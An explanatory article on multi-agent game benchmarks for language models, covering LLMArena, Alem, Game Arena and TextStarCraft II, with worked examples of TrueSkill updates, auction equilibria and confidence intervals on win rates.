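# Benchmarks for language-model agents in multi-agent environments: how they test strategy and coordination, and what they show about safety

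## How a multi-agent test of a language model works

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Multi-agent benchmarks for language models put a model into a game or simulated world where other agents also act, and score how well it plans, competes or cooperates. The settings range from tic-tac-toe and poker to the strategy game StarCraft II and open survival worlds. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of a situation and chooses an action, though some participants can be scripted programs or people.

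Multi-agent tests are of interest partly because companies increasingly deploy language models as agents that act on their own. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to work more and more in settings where success depends on coordination. Coordination means choosing actions that succeed only if they fit what other agents do.

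### Why fixed questions were not enough

Most older benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts with expected answers and a scoring rule. Their makers publish them online, and AI companies train models on text from the internet, so questions and answers end up in the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, call this contamination and consider some risk of it unavoidable for any public test set.

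The programming test SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case of contamination. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and for a year and a half announcements of new models routinely included scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's model could do this from a task's ID alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the score. Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) found correlations of only about 0.65 to 0.72 between model rankings from a private question bank and those from two public tests.

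A game has no fixed set of answers that could leak into a model's training data. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMARENA*, point out that every round of poker starts with a new hand. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* adds that a game gets harder as the opponents get better, so models are less likely to reach the maximum score. Training data can still give models an advantage. Any large model has been trained on a great deal of text about poker strategy, and Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognise crafting recipes in their survival world from an older game it builds on.

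The other reason for the move to multi-agent tests is that single-agent tests leave out how other agents respond. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 1 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. Each hunter should therefore match the other's choice, since 4 beats 3 when the other chooses stag and 3 beats 1 when the other chooses hare. Garrido-Merchán considers this dependence on the other agent's choice to be the whole of the multi-agent problem.

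Garrido-Merchán shows that if all the other agents follow fixed rules, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This holds even if the others keep a finite internal memory that the agent can't see, which only adds hidden information to the problem. A test against unchanging scripted opponents is therefore formally a single-agent test, however many opponents there are.

### One turn, step by step

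The benchmark of Tessera and colleagues, called Alem, makes a good example because they print the full text that a model receives. Three agents share a survival world in which they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and some jobs need several agents at once. A turn goes like this:

1. The game program holds the complete state: the map, the creatures, every agent's health and belongings. No agent sees all of it.
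2. A layer of code converts the state into a separate text for each agent. In the printed example, Agent 1 is a forager at position (25, 24). The text lists a construction site one step north, which two agents must build simultaneously, and a tree that only three agents together can cut. It also gives the teammates' positions and the actions currently allowed. Ahead of all this come the rules of the game and the agent's last eight observations and actions, along with earlier messages and notes.
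3. The model writes a reply. It may reason first, but it must give exactly one action between two tags. It can add a message to teammates (up to 400 characters) and private notes (up to 1,000). The notes matter, since the model carries nothing over to the next turn except what the code puts into the next prompt.
4. The code searches the reply for the action and checks it against the allowed list. If there is no valid action, the code sends an error message and asks again. After a set number of failures it enters "do nothing" on the model's behalf.
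5. The code passes the actions of all three agents to the game together, as one joint action.
6. The game computes the new state and hands out any rewards. Then the cycle repeats, for up to 10,000 steps.

The code in steps 2 to 5 is called the harness. It turns the state of the environment into input for the model and the model's output into actions. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Tessera and colleagues tested thirteen models, and their harness could parse more than 98% of the actions from eleven of them. For Gemma-4-26B, it could parse only between 61% and 64%, so that model's score partly reflects trouble with the reply format. The form of the input can also affect the score. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) normally shows models images of a game. When written descriptions replaced the images in three games, the models played slightly better.

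### The mathematical description

Researchers usually describe such an environment as a partially observable stochastic game. Tessera and colleagues write it as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, A, O, \Omega, T, R \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states. $A$ contains the joint actions, each made up of one action per agent. $O$ contains the possible observations, and $\Omega$ is the rule that determines what each agent observes in a given state. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. $R$ assigns each agent its reward. The game is "stochastic" because chance can affect the next state, and "partially observable" because each agent sees only part of the current one. Chess players see the whole board, so Google DeepMind added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to its public platform for matches between models, according to Kelly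 in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

Garrido-Merchán works through a tiny instance. Someone is trapped behind one of two doors, and both doors are equally likely. Each of two rescuers gets a private hint that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and must pick a door without knowing the other's hint. They score 10 if both pick the right door, −10 if both pick the wrong one, and some penalty $p$ if they split up. Suppose both follow these hints, or signals. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they split with probability 0.32. The expected score is

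$$0.64 \times 10 + 0.04 \times (-10) + 0.32\,p = 6 + 0.32\,p.$$

The rescuers could also ignore the signals and always take the left door, which gives an average of 0. If the penalty for splitting up is 2 points, following the signals is better, with an average of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so the rescuers should ignore them. The signals are equally good in both cases. An observer who saw the second pair ignore the signals might conclude that they had failed to use their information, even though they were playing as well as possible. Garrido-Merchán advises checking the penalty for miscoordination before asking whether agents learned to use their observations.

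The example also suggests why these games are hard in general. A lone agent can summarize its experience as a set of beliefs about the world. An agent with a partner must also consider what the partner has seen, because that affects what the partner does next, and the partner has the same difficulty in predicting the agent.

### Competition, cooperation and mixed motives

Whether a game is competitive or cooperative depends only on the rewards. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff for the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff for the player who chooses the column.

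In pure competition the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The smallest example is matching pennies, where the row player wins if the coins match:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

An opponent can exploit any predictable player here, and the only stable solution is for both to choose at random.

In pure cooperation all agents receive the same reward. Garrido-Merchán's example has two agents who each send a symbol and score if the symbols agree:

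| | Send 0 | Send 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Send 0** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Send 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail because two solutions are equally good and the rules favour neither.

Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
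|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. A good score is much harder to interpret in such a game, because a model gets the highest payoff by defecting against a cooperator, which few people would consider good teamwork.

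### Who plays with whom

In self-play, a model plays against or alongside copies of itself. A homogeneous team consists of copies of one model, while a mixed team combines different models. Many cooperation benchmarks use homogeneous teams by default, presumably because the team's score then reflects only one model.

Success in self-play is weak evidence that an agent will succeed with unfamiliar partners. Suppose that in the symbol game one pair of agents has learned always to send 0, and another pair, trained separately, always to send 1. Both pairs have perfect scores, but if they exchange partners, the new pairs score zero, though no agent has become any worse. Language models don't usually learn their conventions inside the benchmark, but copies of one model share the same habits, and a team of copies may well benefit from this in a way that a team with an unfamiliar partner wouldn't.

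Most of these tests are also zero-shot, meaning that the model gets no training on the task. It relies on the rules in its prompt and what it learned in its general training. It is usually compared with agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In Alem, Tessera and colleagues gave their MARL agents up to a billion steps of practice for the main comparison. In a zero-shot test, a language model that roughly matches such an agent does so without any practice on the task.

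### What the scores depend on

The simplest score is the win rate, which depends heavily on the opponent. In one of the games that Chen, Hu and colleagues use, a single model tries to stay undetected among four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They chose this fairly weak opponent because almost no other model would have won against GPT-4. A different opponent would change every win rate and possibly the ranking of the models.

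Skill ratings such as Elo and TrueSkill deal with this by estimating strength from who beats whom, so that a win over a strong player counts for more. They require many games. Google, for example, plays over a hundred matches between every pair of models for its rankings. They also rate a model only relative to the others in the pool, so the top-rated player in a weak pool may still be bad at the game.

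Other benchmarks report a share of the maximum reward. That share depends on what the designers chose to reward and how they count it. Alem's achievements are worth 376 points in total, and each counts once for the team if any agent unlocks it, so one agent can earn much of a team's score. Alem has a separate score for joint work. Xu and colleagues set random play at 0 and near-perfect play at 100. The best of their fifteen models, OpenAI's o3, averaged 31.4, and four models did worse than random. The 26 people who played the same games averaged 62.7. Without the human average, a reader might take 100 for the ordinary human level.

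No rule can compute some kinds of success, such as negotiating well, so researchers sometimes have another language model grade the transcript. The grade depends on the judge model and its instructions. Chen, Hu and colleagues criticize such grades as often hard to interpret, and prefer rewards that the game itself calculates.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice.

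In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities and tendencies affect performance differently. More of a capability makes success more likely, whereas too little or too much of a tendency such as caution can hurt performance. The researchers predicted model behaviour better from both together than from either alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure choose dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety in this sense.

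Scores in mixed-motive games tend to combine a model's skill with its willingness to cooperate. In one of Xu and colleagues' games, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect coins. The strong model o3 was better at collecting coins but played more selfishly, and scored −0.4, slightly below random play. InternVL3-78B, a much weaker model overall, was more inclined to cooperate and scored 5.0. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that o3 was the less able player. When Xu and colleagues instructed o3 to play a cooperative or a self-interested character, its behaviour and results in such games changed considerably, so its selfishness depended partly on the prompt.

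## LLMArena: seven games and a skill rating

LLMArena is an early benchmark that tests language models in a range of multi-agent games. Chen and colleagues released it in February 2024 with results for 14 models, from GPT-4 down to small open models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Those models are now out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But later suites have kept much of the design, including text versions of familiar games, a skill rating, and a claim about which abilities each game tests.

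### The games

| Game | Abilities it is meant to test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | strategic planning, spatial reasoning | TrueSkill rating |
| Connect Four | strategic planning, spatial reasoning | TrueSkill rating |
| Texas Hold'em | numerical reasoning, opponent modelling, risk assessment | TrueSkill rating |
| Bargain | numerical reasoning, communication, opponent modelling | TrueSkill rating |
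| Bid | numerical reasoning, opponent modelling | average reward |
| Undercover | communication, opponent modelling, team collaboration | share of games won |
| Hanabi | team collaboration, strategic planning, numerical reasoning | average reward |

Opponent modelling means working out what another player knows, wants or is about to do. In Bargain, two models divide a pool of hats, balls and apples. Each is told only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten rounds. Bid is an auction in which two bidders each submit one secret bid, and the higher bidder gets the item and pays that bid.

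In the party game Undercover, four of the five players have the same secret word, such as "camel", and the fifth has a related one, such as "kangaroo". The fifth player is the undercover, but no player is told who that is. In each round, everyone gives a clue about their own word and then votes on who the undercover is. The model under test always plays the undercover, against four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and wins if it survives two rounds.

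Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The pair builds one stack of cards, or "firework", for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. LLMArena uses a small version with two colours and two cards in each hand. On each turn a player has three options:

- spend one of three shared information tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number
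- discard a card to win back a token
- play a card, which costs a life if it doesn't fit

The prompt gives the pair a single life, so the first wrong card presumably ends the game, but elsewhere it sets the limit at three. Each firework scores the value of its highest card, and a perfect game is worth 10 points.

### How a TrueSkill rating changes after a game

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players on its gaming service Xbox Live. The system, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe in *TrueSkill*, keeps an estimate of each player's skill, $\mu$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma$. It assumes that a player's performance in each game varies around their skill with a standard deviation of $\beta$, and that the better performance wins. After each game, it updates the estimates to make the observed result more likely.

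*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update for the winner of a two-player game without draws. With $W$ for the winner and $L$ for the loser, it is

$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\, v(t), \qquad \sigma_W^2 \leftarrow \sigma_W^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c^2}\, w(t)\right]$$

where

$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_L^2}, \quad t = \frac{\mu_W - \mu_L}{c}, \quad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \quad w(t) = v(t)\,(v(t) + t).$$

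Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of $t$. The loser's estimate falls by $\frac{\sigma_L^2}{c} v(t)$. The function $v$ is small when the favourite wins and large after an upset.

In LLMArena every model starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.33. Suppose two new models play each other and $\beta$ has its Xbox value of 4.17. Then $c \approx 13.18$, and since the models have equal estimates, $t = 0$ and $v(0) \approx 0.798$. The winner gains

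$$\frac{8.33^2}{13.18} \times 0.798 \approx 4.2$$

and rises to about 29.2, while the loser falls to about 20.8. The uncertainty of both drops to about 7.2. If the same model wins the rematch, it gains only another 1.8 points. If the other model wins, that model gains 5.7.

The rating update depends only on who won, so a player who wins by a factor of ten gets no more credit than one who wins by a single point, according to Microsoft Research. It also estimates that the system needs at least 12 matches per player in two-player contests, and up to three times as many under less favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues ran more than 50 matches per model in each game and continued until the ratings stabilised.

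LLMArena sets every model's temperature to 0, which means a model always picks the most likely next word and gives nearly the same reply whenever it sees the same prompt. Two such models may play almost the same game of tic-tac-toe again and again, so fifty games between them can contain much less information than fifty games between people. This is less of a problem in poker and Hanabi, because the cards change.

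### What a score of 100 means

Chen and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 has 100 in every game. Averaged over the seven games, Llama-2-70B came second and GPT-3.5-Turbo third, both with 89, and DeepSeek-7B came last with 62. Larger models generally did better. The average for all models was between 78 and 90 in five games, but only 68 in Hanabi and 61 in Bid. Chen and colleagues concluded that numerical reasoning, opponent modelling and team collaboration are especially hard for language models.

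The high averages in the rated games don't show that these games were easier, because the scores are on different scales. In Bid, a score of 0 means that a model made no profit. TrueSkill has no such zero point. Every model starts at 25, and the winner usually gains about as much as the loser gives up, so most ratings stay fairly near 25. On this scale, a model that had never played a game would get 94 in poker and 103 in Bargain. It would beat GPT-4 in Bargain, where GPT-4's rating was only 24.3.

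Dividing the ratings also makes gaps look small. In poker, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 81 and GPT-4 scores 100, from ratings of 21.5 and 26.5. With TrueSkill's standard value of $\beta$, that difference corresponds to an expected win rate of about 80% for GPT-4 in games between the two.

In Undercover, GPT-4's score of 100 represents 27 wins in 100 games. If each vote removed a random player, the undercover would survive both rounds in 60% of games, so even the best model usually gave itself away to GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 25 games as the undercover, but luck can easily shift a count from 100 games by four or five, so the two-game difference means little.

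The published tables are also inconsistent in places. Chen and colleagues call it surprising that Qwen-72B scored 26 points lower in Undercover than the much smaller Qwen-14B, but their table of raw results lists 17 wins for both models.

### Reading a board as text

The models receive the tic-tac-toe or Connect Four board as lines of text. To test how well they interpret it, Chen and colleagues had each of seven models play 100 games against itself, then repeated the games without the prompt's hints about positions. GPT-4 still made no illegal moves in tic-tac-toe, so the prompt must still have included the board, and the hints were probably a list of free squares or columns.

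The rate of illegal moves rose by an average of 59.5 percentage points across tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Llama-2-70B's rate went from 0% to 100% in both games. The average increase was larger in tic-tac-toe, although its board is smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with the vertical direction because vertically adjacent squares are far apart in the text. In Connect Four, a model only has to name a column.

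Win rates also fell, by 38.3 points on average, but they are hard to interpret because each win is also a loss when a model plays itself, and two perfect tic-tac-toe players would always draw. GPT-4's win rate fell from 69% to 31% with no illegal moves, and more draws could explain some of that drop. Three of the models had the same win rate with hints, 56%. Each may have kept replaying one game, with the same random sequence deciding which side's result counted, but this is only a guess.

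For strategic planning, Chen and colleagues used a formula for how good a Connect Four position is:

$$V = 10\,(M_4 - O_4) + 5\,(M_3 - O_3) + 2\,(M_2 - O_2)$$

$M_4$, $M_3$ and $M_2$ count the player's rows of four, three and two, and $O_4$, $O_3$ and $O_2$ count the opponent's. Larger models tended to improve their position by this measure, while smaller ones tended to worsen it. The formula is crude because it gives a row of three that the opponent has already blocked the same credit as an open one. Human players played each of the seven models five times and won all 35 games. Even GPT-4 sometimes missed an immediate winning move.

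### The auction

An advantage of Bid is that agents' bids can be compared with a correct answer from theory. Suppose each bidder's value for the item is a random number between 0 and 100, with all numbers equally likely. One bidder has value $v$ and bids $b$. The rival always bids a fixed share $k$ of its own value, where $k$ is at least one half.

The first bidder wins if the rival's value is below $b/k$, which has probability $b/(100k)$. A win brings a profit of $v - b$, so the expected profit is

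$$(v - b) \times \frac{b}{100k} = \frac{vb - b^2}{100k}.$$

This is largest where the derivative of $vb - b^2$ is zero:

$$v - 2b = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad b = \frac{v}{2}.$$

The best bid is half the bidder's value, whatever $k$ is, so it is still the best reply to a rival who bids too much. If both bidders bid half their value, neither can gain by changing, which makes this an equilibrium. Bidding higher wins more often but earns less on average. Against a rival who bids half, someone with a value of 60 who bids 30 wins 60% of the time and makes 18 on average. A bid of 45.6 wins 91% of the time but makes only 13.1.

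Such high bids were typical. In 100 auctions for each of seven models, median bids averaged 52% above the equilibrium, or about 76% of the bidder's value. All the models except DeepSeek-7B tended to overbid. DeepSeek-67B sacrificed so much profit to win that its average reward was 0.14, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues treat this as a test of numerical reasoning, but the prompt doesn't state how the rival's value is determined or that there is only one rival, and a model would need both facts for the calculation. With $n$ bidders the equilibrium bid is $(n-1)/n$ of one's value, so 76% would be nearly right for an auction with four bidders. The prompt also calls winning the "primary objective" and only then mentions the risk of overpaying. A model that followed these instructions closely might well bid more than half.

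People overbid in such auctions too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with reconstructed results from experiments on people. The models were told to maximize expected profit. Despite this clear goal, the bids of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, were further from the theory's predictions than people's were in five of seven auction formats. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium when bidders' values were private, as they are in Bid.

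### Were the models timid at poker?

To test how models assess risk, Chen and colleagues took 100 poker situations in which a model could see its two private cards and three shared ones. They used simulation to estimate the chance of winning each hand and compared it with the model's action. Three of the seven models always chose "Check and Call", which means staying in the hand without raising. Only GPT-4 bet all its chips, mostly when its chance of winning was very high. It was also the only one to fold, or give up the hand, when its chance was below 40%.

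Chen and colleagues suggest that the other models had learned to be careful about gambling, partly through safety training. If they are right, the poker score reflects willingness to bet as well as skill, since a model could identify an excellent hand and still avoid a large bet.

LLMArena did not test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. The prompt shows the models how to format their answer, using the example "Action: Check and Call". Weak models often copy examples, so the three that always chose this action may have just repeated it. Changing the example would be an easy way to check. GPT-4's bold play also fits poorly with the safety explanation, since OpenAI had put considerable effort into safety training for that model. To separate timidity from poor judgement, researchers could also ask each model to estimate its chance of winning before it acts. If a model with a strong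 hand answers 90% and still only calls, it is timid, but if it answers 50%, it has misjudged the hand.

Another problem is that each game appears to be a single deal, won by whoever has more chips at the end. A player who folds therefore loses for certain, whereas one who calls still has some chance of winning. Folding a weak hand is good poker when the aim is to make money over many hands, but here it can only hurt a model's rating, so the rating rewards different behaviour from the risk test.

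Later designers have tried to remove this ambiguity. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe Google's platform for matches between models, where the poker prompt tells models to maximize expected value. They argue that without this instruction, a model could reasonably choose another goal, such as protecting its chips. The models' playing styles still differed widely. GPT-5.2 voluntarily put money into 96% of its hands and won the most overall, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 55% and lost money. But GPT-5 mini played 90% of its hands and lost far more than any other model, so playing more hands doesn't by itself explain the results.

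### Teamwork without a team

The ability labels fit some games badly. Undercover is supposed to test team collaboration, but the model under test has no teammate. Only the four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo have to work together, and they are the same in every game. A model scores high by going unnoticed, which is closer to deception than to teamwork.

The communication label has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found that a model's clues correctly described its word 95% of the time on average. But a correct description can be a mistake for the undercover player, because it can reveal that their word is different. In one game printed in the paper, the player with "kangaroo" calls it a great jumper while the others talk about humps and deserts.

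Guessing other players' words was much harder. On average, the seven models guessed at least one other player's word correctly in 57% of cases, but all of them in only 6%. GPT-4 did best, guessing them all in 20% of cases. If the model was again the undercover, all four opponents had the same word, so a model that guessed it for one opponent but not for the rest had probably failed to realize that it was the undercover. Chen and colleagues found that only GPT-4 ever realized this and changed its clues accordingly. Better guessing did not always lead to more wins. Qwen-72B guessed at least one word correctly in 66% of cases and Qwen-14B in 2%, but according to the raw results they won equally often.

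In Bargain, the prompt tells each model to get as much value for itself as it can, but the winner is whichever model ends up with more than the other. Suppose one deal would give a model 8 and its opponent 9, while another would give them 4 and 3. A model that follows its instructions should prefer the first deal, but that deal counts as a loss and the second as a win. The rating also gives no credit for finding trades that help both sides, which good negotiators often do.

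Hanabi is the only one of the seven games in which the tested models have a real partner, and that partner is always a copy of the same model. Oddly, AgentLM-7B, a small model that made practically no profit in Bid, scored 98 in Hanabi, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 84 and AgentLM-13B, a larger model of the same family, scored 22. Copies of AgentLM-7B may happen to play in ways that suit each other. Chen and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, which would have shown whether it also plays well with other models.

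The raw rewards suggest a simpler explanation, that hardly any of the models showed teamwork and the differences between the better ones were probably mostly luck. In a game with a maximum of 10 points, GPT-4 averaged 0.45, AgentLM-7B 0.44 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.38. A pair that plays its cards blindly from the first turn should average about 0.40, and ten of the fourteen models are between 0.31 and 0.45. This explanation assumes that the reward is the number of points when the game ends, that the deck has the usual mix of cards, and that one wrong card ends the game.

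This fits with how the models played. Most often revealed cards to their partner but rarely discarded, which is how a pair regains information tokens. They then played cards they knew too little about, and the game ended. The prompt may have contributed again, since its example action is to reveal the partner's yellow cards.

### What came after

LLMArena doesn't seem to have become a standard test. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues discuss several earlier game benchmarks in their introduction, but not LLMArena. It is also missing from the benchmark table in Hao, Ding and colleagues' survey, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Other similar collections have more games. *TextArena*, for example, has over fifty text games, according to *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025).

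A small model also won unexpectedly in *Orak* (2025), a benchmark built on video games. Eight models played against each other in *Street Fighter III*, and Minitron-8B came first, although it had not stood out in the single-player tests. Each pair played at most three rounds, so this result too could be luck.

Game Arena is the most useful comparison for newer models. Its main poker ranking rests on 180,000 hands per model, and each sequence of cards comes up twice with the players' seats swapped, so that both get the same luck. Its score also counts how much a model wins, unlike a TrueSkill rating. The unit is the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Here are the results for seven of the models, all of them current in February 2026:

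| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The best chess player lost money at poker, and Claude Opus 4.5 made money at poker despite being weak at chess. An average over the two games would hide this. The contrast is especially sharp for GPT-5 mini, which came last in poker but bid almost perfectly in the auctions of Shah and colleagues. In LLMArena's scheme, poker and auctions both test numerical reasoning and opponent modelling. If these were general abilities and the games measured them well, we would not expect the same model to be excellent at auctions and terrible at poker.

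The new models face harder conditions than the 2024 models did. In Game Arena's chess matches, they get no list of legal moves and lose the game after four failed attempts at a move. Llama-2-70B could not keep to legal moves even in tic-tac-toe. Weaker models still make more illegal moves as a chess game goes on.

Game Arena's third game, Werewolf, also handles the problem with Undercover better. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the other six try to find them through discussion and votes. Models play on both sides and have real teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate a separate skill for each role from about 31,000 games, which can show where a model is weak when a single win rate would not. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly as the Seer, a villager with secret information, perhaps because it struggled to share what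 it knew without looking suspicious.

Researchers now also use games to train models. Hao and colleagues describe *SPIRAL* and *MARSHAL*, two projects in which language models improve by playing against themselves, and report that the gains carry over to other reasoning tasks. Such training makes zero-shot results harder to interpret, because a new model that does well at a familiar game may have trained on it.

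## TextStarCraft II and its successors: one model commanding a whole side

The games in LLMArena are turn-based, but in StarCraft II, a strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, both sides act continuously, and professionals give hundreds of orders per minute. A match usually has two players, who each pick one of three races: the human Terrans, the technologically advanced Protoss or the fast-breeding Zerg.

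Each player starts with one base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses to produce more workers, buildings and soldiers and to do research. Units also take up supply, and a player who runs out of it can't produce more units until more is available. To win, a player must destroy the enemy's bases. Building a second base brings in more resources later but leaves the army smaller now. The fog of war hides everything that a player's own units can't see, so an attack can come as a surprise. Players use "macro" to mean decisions about the economy and the army as a whole, and "micro" to mean the control of single units in battle.

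In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II. This was a landmark because the game requires long-term planning and, unlike Go, hides much of the situation from the players. AlphaStar learned from human games and then from playing against other versions of itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* that this took massive amounts of human data and computing. A language model has already learned about StarCraft from text and might be able to play without any of that training.

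### TextStarCraft II

Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, built the first widely used environment for testing how a model commands a whole side. TextStarCraft II gives the model six kinds of information as text: its resources and supply, the types and numbers of its units, its buildings, work in progress, visible enemies and the state of its research.

The model makes only macro decisions, such as training a soldier, constructing a building or starting a research project. Scripts do the rest, including choosing the exact spot for a building and the targets in a battle. A win therefore shows that the model ran its economy and army production well enough for the scripts to win the fighting.

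In the main experiments, the model plays Protoss against the game's built-in AI, which plays Zerg. The built-in AI has ten levels. Levels 8 to 10 cheat, for instance by seeing through the fog of war, so level 7 is the strongest that follows the normal rules.

Language models are too slow to answer at every moment of such a game. Ma and colleagues deal with this by a method they call chain of summarization:

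1. The code collects observations until it has a fixed number of them, $K$.
2. It shortens each observation separately. A language model can do this, but most of the experiments used a faster set of rules.
3. It combines the $K$ short versions into one summary of the whole period.
4. The language model reasons about the summary in a prescribed order. It describes and analyses the situation, plans its strategy, considers the opponent's, makes suggestions and finally lists its decisions.
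5. The code searches the reply for decisions and matches them to the allowed actions, even if the wording differs slightly. It puts $K$ actions into a queue.
6. The game carries out one queued action per step, while new observations accumulate for the next round.

In symbols, with $o_i$ for an observation and $a_i$ for an action, this is

$$\hat{o}_i = S_{\text{SF}}(o_i), \quad \sigma = S_{\text{MF}}(\hat{o}_1, \dots, \hat{o}_K), \quad v = \text{CoT}(\sigma), \quad (a_1, \dots, a_K) = \text{Ex}(v).$$

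$S_{\text{SF}}$ and $S_{\text{MF}}$ are the single-frame and multi-frame summaries, CoT ("chain of thought") is the model's reasoning, and Ex extracts the actions. The model needs to answer only once every $K$ steps, but the last action in the queue is based on information that is already $K$ steps old.

In one logged game, the summary at the five-minute mark included an enemy Roach Warren, a building that lets the Zerg produce an early attack unit. The model predicted a possible attack and ordered a cannon and a shield battery. Ma and colleagues contrast this with a game in which AlphaStar failed to prepare for a raid, and conclude that the language model plans more rationally. A few selected scenes can't support that conclusion, and AlphaStar beat top human players, while the language models had trouble with level 6 of the built-in AI.

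### What twenty games can show

Each model played 20 games at level 5. The results are now old, but many later papers use them for comparison. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true win rate, calculated from the number of wins.

| Model | Wins in 20 games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 12 | 39–78% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11 | 34–74% |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 11–47% |
| GLM-4 | 4 | 8–42% |
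| Claude 2.1 | 3 | 5–36% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" rule. For an observed win rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ games, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. GPT-4-Turbo has $\hat{p} = 0.6$ and $n = 20$, so this becomes

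$$\frac{0.6 + 0.096 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.012 + 0.0024}}{1.192} = \frac{0.696 \pm 0.235}{1.192},$$

or 0.39 to 0.78. A model that loses most of its games at this level could easily have won 12 of 20, and so could one that wins three quarters of them.

The table therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4-Turbo is better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. If their true win rates were 60% and 55%, each would have to play about 1,500 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both are very probably better than Claude 2.1. If GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 were equally good, a gap of nine wins would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro is of borderline statistical significance, and the results don't support any ranking of the bottom three.

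Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they assume the games were independent. The models ran at a temperature of 0.1, close to LLMArena's 0, so here too some games may have been near repeats. Ma and colleagues report that most of their models defeated level 5, but they evidently count any model that won at least once, including Claude 2.1, which lost 17 of its 20 games.

### Learning from the winning games

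Ma and colleagues also trained small open models on logs of GPT-3.5-Turbo's games. To save computing, they used only the inputs and decisions, leaving out the reasoning. A model with 7 billion parameters won 9 of 20 games, and one with 1.8 billion won 8. The fine-tuned models had a narrower repertoire than GPT-3.5-Turbo and mostly mass-produced Stalkers, a basic ranged soldier.

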